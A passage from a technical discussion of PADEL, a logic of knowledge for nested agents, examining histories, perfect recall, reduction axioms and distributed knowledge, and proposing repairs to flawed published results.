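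Nalls and Bjorndahl propose that an agent's ability to tell actions apart should vary from world to world. In PADEL this ability already varies, within narrow limits, because participation depends on which agents are inside which. The sensor F in the cabinet does not know whether it is inside device D. If F sends its reading to an agent outside D, D takes part only if F is inside D, so F does not know whether D can identify the message.

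## Histories, memory and what passes from a whole to its subagents

Participation determines what an agent notices during an action. Its knowledge afterwards also depends on its memory, so PADEL evaluates knowledge on histories, which are finite sequences of states and actions.

### Why the present state is not enough

An agent can work out where it is by remembering an action. Knight, Mardare and Panangaden (2011), in *An Epistemic Logic for Labelled Transition Systems*, show this with four states:

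```
s0 ~~~ s1
 |
 a
 ↓
s2 ~~~ s3   (p is true only here)
```

The wavy lines link states that agent i cannot tell apart. Action a leads from s0 to s2 and cannot occur in s1. Suppose the system starts in s0 and the agent observes a. The agent can conclude that the system was in s0 and so is now in s2, where p is false. But the agent's relation on states still links s2 to s3, so the usual knowledge clause, applied to states, implies that the agent does not know that p is false.

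In this logic, two histories are indistinguishable to an agent if they contain the same actions in the same order and the agent cannot tell their states apart at any step.

The agent sees and remembers every action, but it does not choose the actions and cannot see which ones are available. After action $a$, it knows that it was in $s_0$ one step ago, though it did not know this at the time. If $\langle-\rangle$ means "one step ago", then $K_i\langle-\rangle(\text{at } s_0)$ is true and $\langle-\rangle K_i(\text{at } s_0)$ is false, so the order of the operators matters.

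The agent needs very little memory here. Every history with exactly one action ends in s2, so an agent that could only count actions would also exclude s3. Huang and van der Meyden (2011) study agents of this kind in *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking*. In their clock semantics, an agent cannot tell two situations apart if its observation and the time are the same in both. Counting would not be enough if a second action, b, led from s1 to s3. A history with one action could then end in either state, and only an agent that remembered whether the action was a or b would know which.

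Memory can also let an agent know how the present depends on the past. In another example from Knight and colleagues, p is true in s0 and s2 and false in s1 and s3, and a leads from s0 to s2 and from s1 to s3. The agent still cannot tell s0 from s1, or s2 from s3. After a, it does not know whether p is true, but it knows that p is true now if and only if p was true before. If a can also lead from s0 to s3, the agent knows only that if p is true now, it was true before.

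The logic expresses such facts by combining epistemic logic with Hennessy-Milner logic, which describes the actions a system can carry out, and adding operators for the past. It treats each history as a state of a larger system, in which each history can have several possible futures but only one past. Knight, Mardare and Panangaden published the work in 2012 as *Combining Epistemic Logic and Hennessy-Milner Logic*.

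They prove that every formula true in all their models has a proof. This does not extend to consequences of infinite sets of formulas. For example, the formulas "at least one action has happened", "at least two actions have happened", and so on cannot all be true together, because every history is finite. But any finite number of them can be, and a proof uses only finitely many premises, so no proof can derive a contradiction from the whole set. More recently, Aldini et al. (2026) combined S5 with Hennessy-Milner logic in a system called EHML, proved it sound and complete, and gave a procedure for deciding whether a formula is provable.

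### Histories in PADEL

PADEL also compares histories step by step, but an agent identifies only the actions in which it takes part. Let $h = s_0\,\alpha_1\,s_1 \dots \alpha_n\,s_n$ and $h' = s'_0\,\alpha'_1\,s'_1 \dots \alpha'_m\,s'_m$. Then $h \sim_A h'$ if and only if

1. the histories have the same length, so $n = m$;
2. $s_i \sim_A s'_i$ for every $i$ from 0 to $n$; and
3. A cannot tell $\alpha_i$ from $\alpha'_i$ for any $i$ from 1 to $n$.

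The third condition works properly only if participation in each action depends on the state in which that action occurs. This dependence is a premise of the arguments below. A knows φ after history $h$ if φ is true after every history in the model that A cannot distinguish from $h$.

One can think of each history as giving A a record. For each state, the record contains A's process and the processes of all its subagents. For each action, it contains the action if A takes part and a blank otherwise. Two histories are indistinguishable to A exactly when they give A the same record. This makes $\sim_A$ an equivalence relation on histories, so the S5 principles still hold.

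| Account | When an agent cannot tell two situations apart |
|---|---|
| States only | It cannot tell the current states apart |
| Clock semantics | Its current observation and the time are the same |
| Knight and colleagues | All actions are the same, and it cannot tell the states apart at any step |
| PADEL | The number of steps is the same, it cannot tell the states apart at any step, and its own actions are the same and come at the same steps |

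### Perfect recall and counting

Suppose A cannot tell two histories apart. Removing the last action and the last state from both leaves two shorter histories that still meet all three conditions, so A could not tell those apart either. Conversely, once A can tell two histories apart, it can tell all their continuations apart. This is perfect recall. With the past operator of Knight and colleagues, one can write it as

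$K_A\varphi \rightarrow [\alpha]K_A\langle-\rangle\varphi$

If A knows φ now, then after any action it knows that φ was true one step ago, even if φ is no longer true. For example, if sensor F enters device D, D no longer knows that F is outside, because that is now false, but it knows that F was outside one step ago.

This memory is separate from the agent's process. Suppose A starts with $send\ m.\mathbf{0}$ in one history and $send\ m'.\mathbf{0}$ in another. After A sends the message, its process is $\mathbf{0}$ in both, yet A still knows which message it sent. By the same rule, an overwritten register would still count as knowing its old contents. Perfect recall suits an agent that keeps a full log, but not a register or an AI system that discards earlier text.

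The requirement of equal length lets every agent count the actions that have happened anywhere in the system, including those in which it took no part. Suppose the model has one starting point and allows only one sequence of actions, in which A sends B a reading and B then sends it to F. A fourth agent that takes part in neither action always knows how far the reading has travelled, because it knows whether zero, one or two actions have occurred.

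That is reasonable if all agents share a clock that advances with each action, but much less reasonable for a molecule sealed in a compartment while reactions happen elsewhere. A modeller could remove the ability to count by deleting the blanks from each agent's record, along with the repeated states on either side of them. Chandy and Misra's processes are like this, since each observes only its own events.

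### A part that was inside throughout

In PADEL, if a whole cannot tell two histories apart, its subagents are not supposed to be able to either, so that the whole knows everything they know. Yermakova and Baltag state the condition on histories as a proposition: if A is a subagent of C and C cannot tell $h$ from $h'$, then neither can A.

The proposition is true if A was inside C in every state of $h$. Suppose it was, and $h \sim_C h'$. Then the histories have the same length, and at every step C cannot tell their two states apart. Since A is inside C, A cannot tell them apart either. C also has the same subagents in both states at each step, so A is inside C throughout $h'$.

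For the actions, there are two cases:

- If C takes part in $\alpha_i$, then $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha'_i$ are the same action. A has the same subagents in both of the states where the action occurs, so it takes part in both histories or in neither. Either way, its record has the same entry.
- If C takes part in neither action, no executor is C or inside C. Everything inside A is also inside C, so A takes part in neither action, and its record has a blank in both histories.

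A's record is therefore the same in both histories, which completes the proof.

It follows, as it did for single states, that C knows whatever A knows.

C also knows what A does not know. Suppose A does not know φ after $h$. Then φ is false after some history $g$ that A cannot tell from $h$. Let $h'$ be any history that C cannot tell from $h$. By the proposition, A cannot tell $h'$ from $h$, and by transitivity it cannot tell $h'$ from $g$. So A does not know φ after $h'$ either. Since $h'$ was arbitrary, C knows that A does not know φ:

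$\neg K_A\varphi \rightarrow K_C\neg K_A\varphi$

The same argument gives $K_A\varphi \rightarrow K_C K_A\varphi$. For every sentence, a whole knows whether a part that has always been inside it knows that sentence. In the cabinet, for example, E knows that sensor F does not know whether it is inside device D.

### A part that joined later

The proposition as published requires A to be inside C only in the last state of the history. This is not enough, as a small example shows. Let A, B and C be side by side in E, with these processes:

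- $s_0(A) = receive\ m.enter.\mathbf{0} + receive\ m'.enter.\mathbf{0}$
- $s_0(B) = send\ m.\mathbf{0} + send\ m'.\mathbf{0}$
- $s_0(C) = accept.\mathbf{0}$

In history $h$, B sends A the message $m$, and then A enters C. History $h'$ is the same except that B sends $m'$. After either message, A's process is $enter.\mathbf{0}$ and B's is $\mathbf{0}$, so the two histories pass through the same states. The records of A and C are as follows.

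| Step | A's record in h | A's record in h′ | C's record in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ready to receive m or m′ | Ready to receive m or m′ | Ready to accept |
| First action | B sends A m | B sends A m′ | Blank |
| Next state | Ready to enter | Ready to enter | Ready to accept |
| Second action | A enters C | A enters C | A enters C |
| Last state | $\mathbf{0}$ | $\mathbf{0}$ | A is inside; A's process is $\mathbf{0}$ |

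A is inside C at the end of both histories. C cannot tell the histories apart but A can, so the proposition is false as stated. The proof for a permanent part fails here at the first action, which involves A but not C, because A is still outside C.

The histories end in the same state, so this example does not give a fact about containment that A knows and C does not. Adding an agent D with the process $\mathbf{0}$ gives such a fact. In the first starting state, D is inside B, and B can send only $m$, the message that D is inside B. In the second, D is beside B in E, and B can send only $m'$, the message that D is not inside B. A and C start with the same processes as before.

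If the model contains only these two starts and their continuations, it has six histories: two with no actions, two with one action and two with two actions. The records of A and C are the same as in the table. After $h$, A knows that D is inside B, because $h$ is the only history with two actions in which A received $m$. C cannot exclude $h'$, in which D is outside B, so C does not know where D is:

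$A <^+ C \wedge K_A(D <^+ B) \wedge \neg K_C(D <^+ B)$

C does know that A knows whether D is inside B, because B has told A in both histories with two actions. Unlike C, the container E knows which message B sent, because A and B were inside E throughout and so E took part in the exchange.

Allowing only two starts makes the example easy to check, but a similar failure occurs when the model allows every possible start. Suppose D is inside A, and A, B and C are side by side in E. D leaves A, and then A enters C. A took part in both actions, so it knows that D and C are now directly inside the same agent, and hence that D is inside E if and only if C is. C took no part in the first action. As far as C can tell, that action was a message between A and B, and D was never in E, so C does not know that D is inside E if and only if C is.

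The proposition would also fail if every action were public, as in the work of Knight and colleagues. Suppose A starts with $enter.\mathbf{0} + exit.\mathbf{0}$ in one history and with $enter.\mathbf{0}$ in another, and immediately enters C in both. Both histories then contain the same single action and leave A with the process $\mathbf{0}$. A can tell the two starts apart, but C cannot, because A was not yet inside it.

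In all these examples, A remembers something that its present process does not reflect. If the process did reflect it, C would have the information as soon as A entered. For instance, if A were ready to pass on the message it had received, its process inside C would be $send\ m.\mathbf{0}$ in one history and $send\ m'.\mathbf{0}$ in the other, and C could tell the last states apart. More generally, the published proposition holds in any model where A's present process determines A's whole record, because if C cannot tell two histories apart, A has the same process at the end of both, and therefore the same record.

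The failure conflicts with monotonicity, because Yermakova and Baltag hold that an agent's knowledge depends partly on its memory. Under their definition, a whole gets a new part's present process but not its memory.

It also affects their proof system. They list, as a consequence of their axioms, a formula under which a whole knows whatever follows from its own information combined with that of its current parts. In the example with D, A's information alone is enough to determine where D is, yet C does not know it, so the formula is false. If the axioms do imply it, the proof system is not sound, contrary to the theorem in the paper. The bibliography dblp lists only the 2012 version of the paper, and neither a correction nor the text of Yermakova's master's thesis, from which the work came, appears to be available online.

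Under the definition, whether a company knows what an employee has said can depend on when it hired her. If an accountant confesses a theft to her sister while working for the company, the company takes part in the conversation and never forgets it. If she confessed before she was hired and her process keeps no trace of the theft or the confession, the company does not learn of it by hiring her. The second result is closer to how people ordinarily speak of what a company knows, but it violates monotonicity. To preserve monotonicity for new parts, the definition would have to change so that a part brings its past record when it joins.

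## What a whole knows after a part joins, leaves or merges

Under one rule in PADEL's proof system, a new part brings its past record with it, so after A enters C, C knows exactly what A and C together could have worked out beforehand about the result of the entry. The rule is one of the system's reduction axioms, which turn claims about knowledge after an action into claims about knowledge before it. One direction of the rule is false under the published relation on histories, but the whole rule is true under a different definition of what agents remember.

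### How reduction axioms work

Public announcement logic has the simplest examples. Write $[p!]q$ for "after a truthful announcement of p, q holds". The axiom for knowledge is

$[p!]K_A q \leftrightarrow (p \rightarrow K_A[p!]q)$

This means that A knows q after the announcement if and only if, provided p is true, A already knows that announcing p would make q true. Another axiom says that announcements leave basic facts as they are, so $[p!]q \leftrightarrow (p \rightarrow q)$ when q is a basic fact. Together the two axioms show that A knows a basic fact p once someone has announced it:

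$[p!]K_A p \leftrightarrow (p \rightarrow K_A[p!]p) \leftrightarrow (p \rightarrow K_A(p \rightarrow p))$

The last formula mentions no announcement, and it is always true because A knows every logical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) explains that if such axioms cover every kind of sentence, each sentence with announcements is provably equivalent to one without. A complete proof system for knowledge alone then yields a complete one for knowledge and announcements.

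### PADEL's rules for knowledge

For agents that take part in an action α, all of PADEL's rules have the form

$[\alpha]K_X\varphi \leftrightarrow (\langle\alpha\rangle\top \rightarrow \dots)$

The dots stand for what must be true before α can take place. In the table, $DK_{A,C}$ means that A and C have distributed knowledge.

| Action | Agent X | Condition before the action |
|---|---|---|
| A and C communicate | A, C, and any agent that contains either | $K_X[\alpha]\varphi$ |
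| A enters C | A, and any agent that contains C | $K_X[\alpha]\varphi$ |
| A enters C | C | $DK_{A,C}[\alpha]\varphi$ |
| A exits C | A, C, and any agent that contains A | $K_X[\alpha]\varphi$ |
| A merges with C and takes over its contents | Any agent that contains A | $K_X[\alpha]\varphi$ |
| A merges with C and takes over its contents | A | $DK_{A,C}[\alpha]\varphi$ |

Suppose sensor B can send only its actual reading, and it sends sensor A the message that y is 0. Before the message, A does not know that y is 0. But in every situation A considers possible, either B cannot send this message or y is 0. So A already knows that y would be 0 after the message, and once the message arrives, A knows that y is 0 by the first rule.

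Only C's rule refers to distributed knowledge, because only C gains a new part when A enters it. A learns that the move has happened but gets no access to C's contents, and the container E already contained both agents.

The action $[\alpha]$ has to stay inside the scope of the distributed knowledge operator. If the rule had φ instead of $[\alpha]\varphi$, it would imply that C knows, after A enters, that A is outside C, because this was known before. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) describes a similar problem for groups whose members share everything they know. Agents 1 and 2 can have distributed knowledge that p is true and that agent 1 does not know p. Once they share their information, agent 1 knows p, so the second part is no longer true.

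Baltag and Smets have a rule of the same form for an agent b that reads other agents' databases:

$[!\alpha]K_b\varphi \leftrightarrow D_{\alpha(b)}[!\alpha]\varphi$

Here $!\alpha$ is the act of reading, $\alpha(b)$ is the group of b and the agents whose databases b reads, and D stands for distributed knowledge. The rule is valid because b gains every distinction those agents can draw, whether from present observation or from memory. Everyone in this setting knows who reads whose database. *Logic of (Common or Distributed) Knowledge* (2025) also covers readings that others may not notice. This is closer to PADEL, where agents outside E cannot tell that A has entered C.

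PADEL's rules rely on two conditions that its definitions do not guarantee, and the arguments below assume both:

- An agent never has two ways of using the same capability that lead to different results. If A's process is $enter.P + enter.Q$, the same action can lead to two different states, although one of PADEL's axioms says that it leads to at most one.
- No agent's name stands behind a capability. If A's process is $receive\ m.F$, receiving m makes F a part of A. A then learns F's process, which the rule for communication does not take into account.

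### Why the entry rule fails

One direction of the entry rule is valid under the published relation. If C knows φ after A enters, then A and C had distributed knowledge beforehand that φ would hold after the entry. Consider any earlier history in which A can enter C and which neither A nor C can tell from the actual one. After A enters in that history, C has the same record as in the actual case, and since C knows φ in the actual case, φ is true in that history too.

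The earlier counterexample to inheritance, in which B tells A where agent D is before A enters C, refutes the other direction. Before the entry, A and C have distributed knowledge that D will still be inside B afterwards. Once A has entered, C does not know this, because A's process keeps no record of the message.

The merger rule fails for the same reason. If B tells C where D is and C then merges into A, A takes over C's contents and remaining program, but the message may not be recorded in either.

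### A definition under which newcomers bring their records

The entry rule becomes valid if C also receives A's record. An agent's view of a history is still its record of states and actions, but if another agent enters or merges into this one, the record of that action now also contains the other agent's whole view up to that point.

Two histories are now indistinguishable to an agent if the agent has the same view in both. Without the addition, this relation is the published one. The definition is recursive, since the newcomer's view may contain the views of agents that joined it earlier, but it avoids circularity because the newcomer's view covers a history one action shorter.

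*Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026) uses a similar recursion for groups that share all their information. After a group shares, each member can tell two histories apart if any member could before. If a and b share their information, and then b and c do, c has the information of all three, but a has only its own and b's. In PADEL, information passes only from the newcomer to the whole, but it accumulates in the same way. If A enters B, and B later enters C, then C receives A's record as part of B's.

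The repaired definition makes the inheritance proposition true. If X is inside W at the end of history h, and W cannot tell h from h′, then X cannot tell them apart either.

The proof is by induction on the number of actions. With no actions, the claim is the result for single states. For longer histories, let h be a history g followed by action α, and h′ be g′ followed by α′. W has the same view of h and h′, so it has the same view of g and g′. At the end of h and h′, W contains the same agents with the same processes, so X and its subagents have the same processes in both. We still have to compare X's views of g and g′, and its entries for the last action.

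- **X was already inside W before the last action.** By the induction hypothesis, X has the same view of g and g′. As in the proof for a permanent part, X's entries are either both blank or record the same action. They could then differ only if some agent Y joined X and had different views of g and g′. But X and Y were side by side in a container that is W or is inside W. So Y was inside W as well, and by the induction hypothesis it had the same view of g and g′.
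- **X came into W through the last action.** Then X is, or was inside, an agent Y that entered W or merged into it. W's entry contains Y's whole view, so Y has the same view of g and g′. By the induction hypothesis, so does anything that was inside Y, including X. The action is the same in both histories and no agent joined X, so X's entries are the same too.

The entry rule follows from a similar comparison. Suppose A enters C after g, and consider any g′ after which the same entry is possible. If A and C each have the same view of g and g′, then they and all their subagents have the same processes before the entry, and therefore also after it, so C's new view is the same in both cases. Conversely, C's new view contains both its own old view and A's, so it can be the same only if both old views were. C therefore knows φ after the entry exactly when φ would hold after the same entry from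 every g′ for which both old views are the same as for g. This is the meaning of $DK_{A,C}[\alpha]\varphi$. The same argument proves the merger rule.

In the example, A's view contains B's message, so C now learns where D is. The formula expressing that a whole knows whatever follows from the combined information of its current parts also becomes valid, because if the whole cannot tell two histories apart, none of its parts can either.

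C keeps this information if A later leaves, because a view only gets longer. C does not learn what happens to A afterwards unless C takes part or another agent tells it. Barrière, Maubert and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic*, describe a practical case of this kind, in which engineers monitor a system for faults and one sensor fails. The remaining sensors may still be enough to detect every later fault, even if they would not have been enough from the start, because the lost sensor had already supplied crucial information.

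### When each definition fits

Under the published relation, C has live access to A from the moment of entry, and under the repaired one it also has A's archive. Barrière and colleagues treat a change in how an agent observes a system as live access, since the new way of observing does not apply to the past. Their security example shows that even live access can be enough to reveal a secret. A user who stays at either of two clearance levels never learns it, but a user who switches from the first level to the second can learn it by combining what she now sees with what she remembers.

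The repaired definition fits a merger in which one company takes over the other's files. The published relation fits better if the other company destroyed its files before the merger.

Neither definition correctly describes what a company knows after it hires a new employee. Under the repaired definition, the company knows on her first day everything her previous employer told her in confidence. The published definition avoids this but still has the earlier problem with private conversations, which comes from monotonicity and remains whatever knowledge she brings with her. Under both definitions, the company also keeps everything it knew through her after she leaves, whereas real companies often lose knowledge when people leave.

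When one cell engulfs another, it acquires the molecules that are present. Any chemical traces of past events are part of the engulfed cell's present state, so the larger cell has them under either definition. If past events left no traces, the engulfed cell has no record of them, and the unrealistic assumption is that it remembered them. Removing memory from all agents would also restore inheritance, because inheritance holds for single states, but it would break the rule for communication, since an agent could forget a message as soon as it received it.

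### Agents that take no part

PADEL has one further rule, for an agent X that takes no part in α:

$[\alpha]K_X\varphi \leftrightarrow \bigwedge_\beta(\langle\alpha\rangle\top \rightarrow [\beta]\varphi)$

The large symbol stands for "and", applied to every action β that X cannot tell from α. The rule requires X to be inside both executors, which is too narrow given the definition of participation. The rule also fails when X is inside both, because its right-hand side leaves out what X knows.

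For example, suppose X is inside A, and A leaves C. Elsewhere, D is inside B, and no agent can move D. D will still be inside B whichever action takes place, so the right-hand side is true for the sentence "D is inside B". The rule then implies that X knows D is inside B. But the model may also contain a starting state in which D is beside B and X's process is the same, and then X does not know this.

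The correct rule has a knowledge operator before each action:

$[\alpha]K_X\varphi \leftrightarrow (\langle\alpha\rangle\top \rightarrow \bigwedge_\beta K_X[\beta]\varphi)$

It applies to any X that takes no part in α. The variable β ranges over all actions whose executors are neither X nor inside X. In words, X knows φ after an action it did not notice if and only if it knew beforehand that φ would hold whichever unnoticed action took place. This is valid under both relations because the action adds only unchanged processes and a blank to X's record.

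In Ågotnes and Wáng's logic, the formula for what an outsider knows needs only one knowledge operator, as in $R_G K_i\varphi \leftrightarrow K_i R_G\varphi$, where $R_G$ means "after group G has shared its information" and i is not in G. Every outsider knows that the sharing has taken place, as when people see a group go into a closed room, so outsiders have no alternative actions to consider.

If agents could not count steps, the rule for non-participants would be even simpler, since X's knowledge would not change after an unnoticed action. Balbiani and colleagues prove the corresponding rule for agents without a shared clock, but the rules for participants become more complicated. After a and b share their information, b must allow that a may have since shared with d and learned more. The proof system Balbiani and colleagues give therefore needs a rule with infinitely many premises, to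 cover every sequence of sharings that an agent might have missed.

### Soundness, model checking and completeness

Yermakova and Baltag state that PADEL's proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only valid formulas. They prove a few axioms but none of the rules for knowledge after an action, and say that the rest follows from the definitions. The rules for entering, merging and non-participants are all invalid under the published relation, so the soundness theorem is false as stated.

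One rule about containment also fails. Under this rule, a merger of A with C does not change what X is directly inside if X is not directly inside A. But the direct parts of C move to A, so the condition should be that X is not directly inside C. These failures disappear with this correction, the corrected rule for non-participants, the repaired view and the two conditions on capabilities.

Yermakova and Baltag also claim that model checking is decidable on finite models, which means that an algorithm can determine whether a given formula is true after a given history. They argue that the axioms cover every way of combining the operators, but the axioms include no rule for what C knows after it merges into A, and none for distributed knowledge after an action.

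Both gaps are easy to fill under the repaired definition. C's knowledge after the merger follows the usual pattern, with $K_C[\alpha]\varphi$ as the condition. For a group G with at least one member that takes part in α, the rule is

$[\alpha]DK_G\varphi \leftrightarrow (\langle\alpha\rangle\top \rightarrow DK_{G'}[\alpha]\varphi)$

where G′ is G together with any agent whose view a member of G receives through α. If no member takes part, the rule for non-participants applies with $DK_G$ in place of $K_X$.

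The claim about model checking is still true, for a simpler reason. Each action uses up two capabilities, and PADEL has no way of copying a process, so only finitely many histories can follow from any starting state. If the model has finitely many starting states, an algorithm can list all the histories, work out which ones each agent can tell apart, and evaluate the formula directly. This works for both relations.

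Yermakova and Baltag leave open whether the system is complete, that is, whether it proves every valid formula. The usual argument from reduction axioms cannot be used because the rules cannot remove every mention of an action. In public announcement logic, the condition for announcing p is p itself, but PADEL's condition $\langle\alpha\rangle\top$ still mentions α, and its language has no other way to say that an agent is ready to enter. Two models with a single starting state and the same tree can satisfy the same action-free sentences even though A can enter C in only one of them. In Baltag and Smets's logic, an agent can always read a database, so they avoid this problem and prove completeness by reduction. For PADEL, the natural first step would be to add sentences that describe capabilities.

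### Chains of information and trees of agents

Deciding whether agents have strategies that guarantee a result is harder when each agent can act only on its own information. In *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, Maubert and Murano (2018) study a logic that combines such questions with claims about knowledge, for agents with perfect recall. No algorithm can answer every question in this logic, but they give one for the hierarchical cases, in which a strategy introduced inside the scope of another must use observations at least as fine as the outer one's. The algorithm also requires that claims about knowledge not depend on strategies introduced outside them.

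*Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard, 2015) defines hierarchical information as a single ordering of all the players in which each player has the information of everyone below them. Without such an ordering, synthesizing distributed strategies is undecidable even for two players who cooperate against an unpredictable environment.

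A tree of agents generally does not provide this ordering. In the cabinet, sensor A, device D and cabinet E form a chain, because D has A's information and E has D's. But sensors A and B are siblings, and each knows a bit that the other does not. So a question about strategies for D and E can be hierarchical, but one that requires separate strategies for A and B is not. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) identifies public actions as the other main setting in which such problems become decidable, but actions in PADEL are hidden from every agent that does not take part in them.

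For claims about knowledge alone, model checking can be decidable even if the agents' information is not ordered in a chain. Barrière and colleagues show this for a logic of knowledge and time with perfect recall, in which several agents can change how they observe the system.

Berwanger and colleagues show that the problem remains decidable even if the order of players changes during play. The order may also lapse from time to time, provided that it always returns and that all players can observe whatever decides whether they win. Entering and leaving could produce this pattern. Under the repaired definition, C has all of A's information as soon as A enters, and the two may become incomparable again after A leaves. But the theorem does not directly cover this case, because players in these games receive one of a fixed, finite set of observations in each round, whereas C can receive a record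 of any length in a single step.

With finitely many starting states, PADEL in its present form has only finitely many histories, so an algorithm can try every possible strategy. Questions about strategies are therefore decidable even without a chain. Chains would start to matter for decidability if PADEL had processes that can repeat, as BioAmbients does.

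## Pooled knowledge of the parts

The rules for entering and merging rely on distributed knowledge, which is also a natural first answer to the question of what a whole knows: it knows whatever follows from the information of all its parts. For a group G, one takes the intersection of the members' relations:

$\sim_G \;=\; \bigcap_{i \in G} \sim_i$

The relation $\sim_G$ links two worlds only if every member's relation links them, so the group can exclude a world if any one member can. $DK_G\varphi$ is true in $w$ if and only if $\varphi$ is true in every world $v$ such that $w \sim_G v$.

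In the two-sensor example, A's relation links only worlds with the same x, and B's links only worlds with the same y, so $\sim_{\{A,B\}}$ links each world only to itself. In world 10, the sensors together know that x and y differ. Sensor A alone does not know this because it cannot exclude 11, and sensor B alone does not because it cannot exclude 00. Neither reading by itself is evidence about whether x and y differ, since each leaves open one world where they are equal and one where they differ.

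### A set of processes as a knower

Chandy and Misra allow any set of processes to have knowledge. In their model a computation is a finite sequence of events, and a process cannot tell two computations apart if its own events are the same in both. A set P cannot tell them apart if none of its processes can. If [P] stands for this relation, then

$[P \cup Q] = [P] \cap [Q]$

A larger set therefore has a finer relation and knows at least as much. It can also distinguish some computations that the smaller set cannot. If process p belongs to P but not to Q, then P can tell a computation that ends with an event of p from the same computation without that event, but Q cannot. This argument requires p to have an event in some computation, which Chandy and Misra ensure by excluding processes that never do anything.

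A message in transit is a simple case of pooled knowledge. The sender does not know whether the message has arrived, and the receiver does not know that it was sent. But the sender's record includes sending the message and the receiver's record does not include receiving it, so together they know that it is in transit.

The set of all processes knows every fact the model can describe, because two computations that look the same to every process contain the same events, perhaps in a different order, and Chandy and Misra consider only facts that do not depend on such differences in order. A single process may need many messages to acquire this pooled knowledge. For example, all the processes together know that a computation has terminated as soon as it does, but Chandy and Misra show that an algorithm for detecting termination needs, in general, at least as many extra messages as the computation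 itself used.

Messages between members of a group of processes P count as internal events of P, and only messages to or from processes outside P count as sent or received by P. A fact is local to a set of processes if those processes always know whether it is true. Chandy and Misra prove that internal events of P neither add to nor reduce what P knows about facts local to the processes outside it. Messages within the group can spread knowledge of these facts among its members, but they cannot give the group any that it did not already have.

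### Chains of messages

Learning what another knows requires communication. Suppose Q does not know b at first, but P later knows that Q knows b. Chandy and Misra prove that a chain of events must lead from Q to P between those times. Each link in the chain runs either from an event to a later event in the same process or from the sending of a message to its receipt.

The proof is short given their basic theorem about chains. If there is no chain from Q to P, the theorem guarantees a third computation that Q cannot tell from the earlier one and P cannot tell from the later one. In the later computation P knows that Q knows b, so Q also knows b in the third. But Q cannot tell the third from the earlier one, so Q already knew b in the earlier one, contrary to the assumption. The same reasoning covers longer sequences, such as P knowing that Q knows that R knows b, which requires a chain from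 R through Q to P.

Once P knows that Q knows b, Q can lose its knowledge of b only after a chain in the opposite direction, from P to Q. In the example of five processes that pass a token along a line, r holds the token and knows that q knows that p does not hold it. Since p can get the token only through q, q can lose this knowledge only after r has sent the token to q.

The theorem also holds for sets that overlap, but its condition may then be easy to meet. If Q is a subset of P, every event of Q is also an event of P, so one event can serve as the whole chain, and P knows what Q has learned without any message. A controller outside Q needs a message. In the second design of the two-sensor device, for example, the single register can reflect sensor A's reading only if a signal from A reaches it. A whole therefore knows what its parts know without any message if it is modeled as the set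 of its parts, but not if it is modeled as one more process beside them.

### The pool and the whole in PADEL

A whole in PADEL is in effect the pool of its parts plus one extra member, whose local state is the whole's own process. The whole also knows its own structure because that process lists its direct parts.

Yermakova and Baltag express the result in an axiom: if $B_1, \dots, B_n$ are all inside A, then

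$DK_{B_1,\dots,B_n}\varphi \rightarrow K_A\varphi$

For single states, this follows directly from the definitions, because A's relation compares every process that the parts' relations compare. For histories, it holds if the parts have been inside A throughout, or if parts that join later bring their records with them.

The converse fails in the cabinet with five agents. Sensors A and B together can narrow the 16 states to four, while device D can narrow them to two because it also knows that sensor F is outside.

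Suppose that F is inside D. The three sensors together know all three bits, but they cannot tell whether F is inside D or beside it, because their own processes would be the same in both cases. So D knows that they are its parts, but they do not know this even together. In the original four-world example, however, D's process is $A \mid B$ in every world, so it adds no distinction and D knows exactly what its sensors know together. Other logics let a group's relation be finer than the intersection of its members' relations without specifying where the extra information comes from.

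### What the members can tell each other

People often explain distributed knowledge as what the members of a group would know if they talked to each other. This explanation works for sensors that can report their bits, but it can fail if the members cannot express what they know or if talking changes the facts in question.

Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer examine the first problem in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed*. Under their principle of full communication, whatever a group knows must follow logically from sentences that individual members know. They give a six-state model in which this fails, and credit Mark Ryan with pointing out that four states are enough. Roelofsen (2005), in *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics*, uses a four-world model with exactly the same relations as the two sensors.

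The difference from the earlier example is in the vocabulary. Suppose the only basic sentence is e, "x equals y", and that one can build further sentences only with "not", "and", "A knows" and "B knows". Let the actual world be 00:

```
00 ──A── 01
 │        │
 B        B
 │        │
10 ──A── 11      (e is true in 00 and 11)
```

The group knows e, because it can exclude every world but 00. Swapping 0 and 1 in both bits exchanges 00 with 11 and 01 with 10, but preserves the pattern of links and the truth value of e. So any sentence the members could say has the same truth value at 00 as at 11, and the same at 01 as at 10.

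In 00, sensor A knows the sentences that are true in both 00 and 01, which are therefore true in all four worlds. Sensor B knows the sentences that are true in both 00 and 10, which are again those true in all four. The two sensors know exactly the same sentences, so pooling their knowledge adds nothing. All these sentences are true in 01, where e is false, so e does not follow from them.

If the language also has sentences for the individual bits, A can report that x is 0 and B can report that y is 0, and e follows. More generally, van der Hoek and colleagues prove that full communication holds in every finite model in which each world has a sentence true only there. In such a model, each member can describe the worlds it has excluded, so the others can exclude them too. Full communication can fail in a finite model without such sentences and in an infinite model with them.

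Roelofsen's explanation is that in world 00, sensor A can exclude world 10 even though every sentence A knows is true in 10, so A cannot convey this exclusion by stating what it knows. Roelofsen calls a model tight if, whenever an agent can exclude a world, the agent knows some sentence that is false there. In finite models, tightness is enough for full communication. Infinite models also need a condition called saturation, which ensures that they contain enough worlds. Roelofsen returned to the topic in the article *Distributed Knowledge* (2007).

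This failure is serious for people who can share only what they can put into words, but less so for parts of a machine. A wire from sensor B can carry a high voltage when y is 1 and a low voltage when y is 0, whether or not anyone has a sentence for y, because the signal depends on B's local state. Distributed knowledge is therefore a good guide to what a designer could extract from the parts by adding suitable connections, but less reliable for what the parts could establish with a given set of messages.

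### A fact that talking destroys

The second problem arises even if the members can express everything. In world 10, the sentence "y is 0, and A does not know that y is 0" is true. The two sensors together can exclude every other world, so the sentence is distributed knowledge. B knows it alone, because A does not know y in any of the four worlds.

But A can never know it. If A knew the whole sentence, A would know the first half, that y is 0. A would also know the second half, and since whatever an agent knows is true, A would not know that y is 0, a contradiction. Balbiani and colleagues observe that even sending A the entire sentence only makes it false. With perfect recall, A can know afterwards that the sentence was true one step ago.

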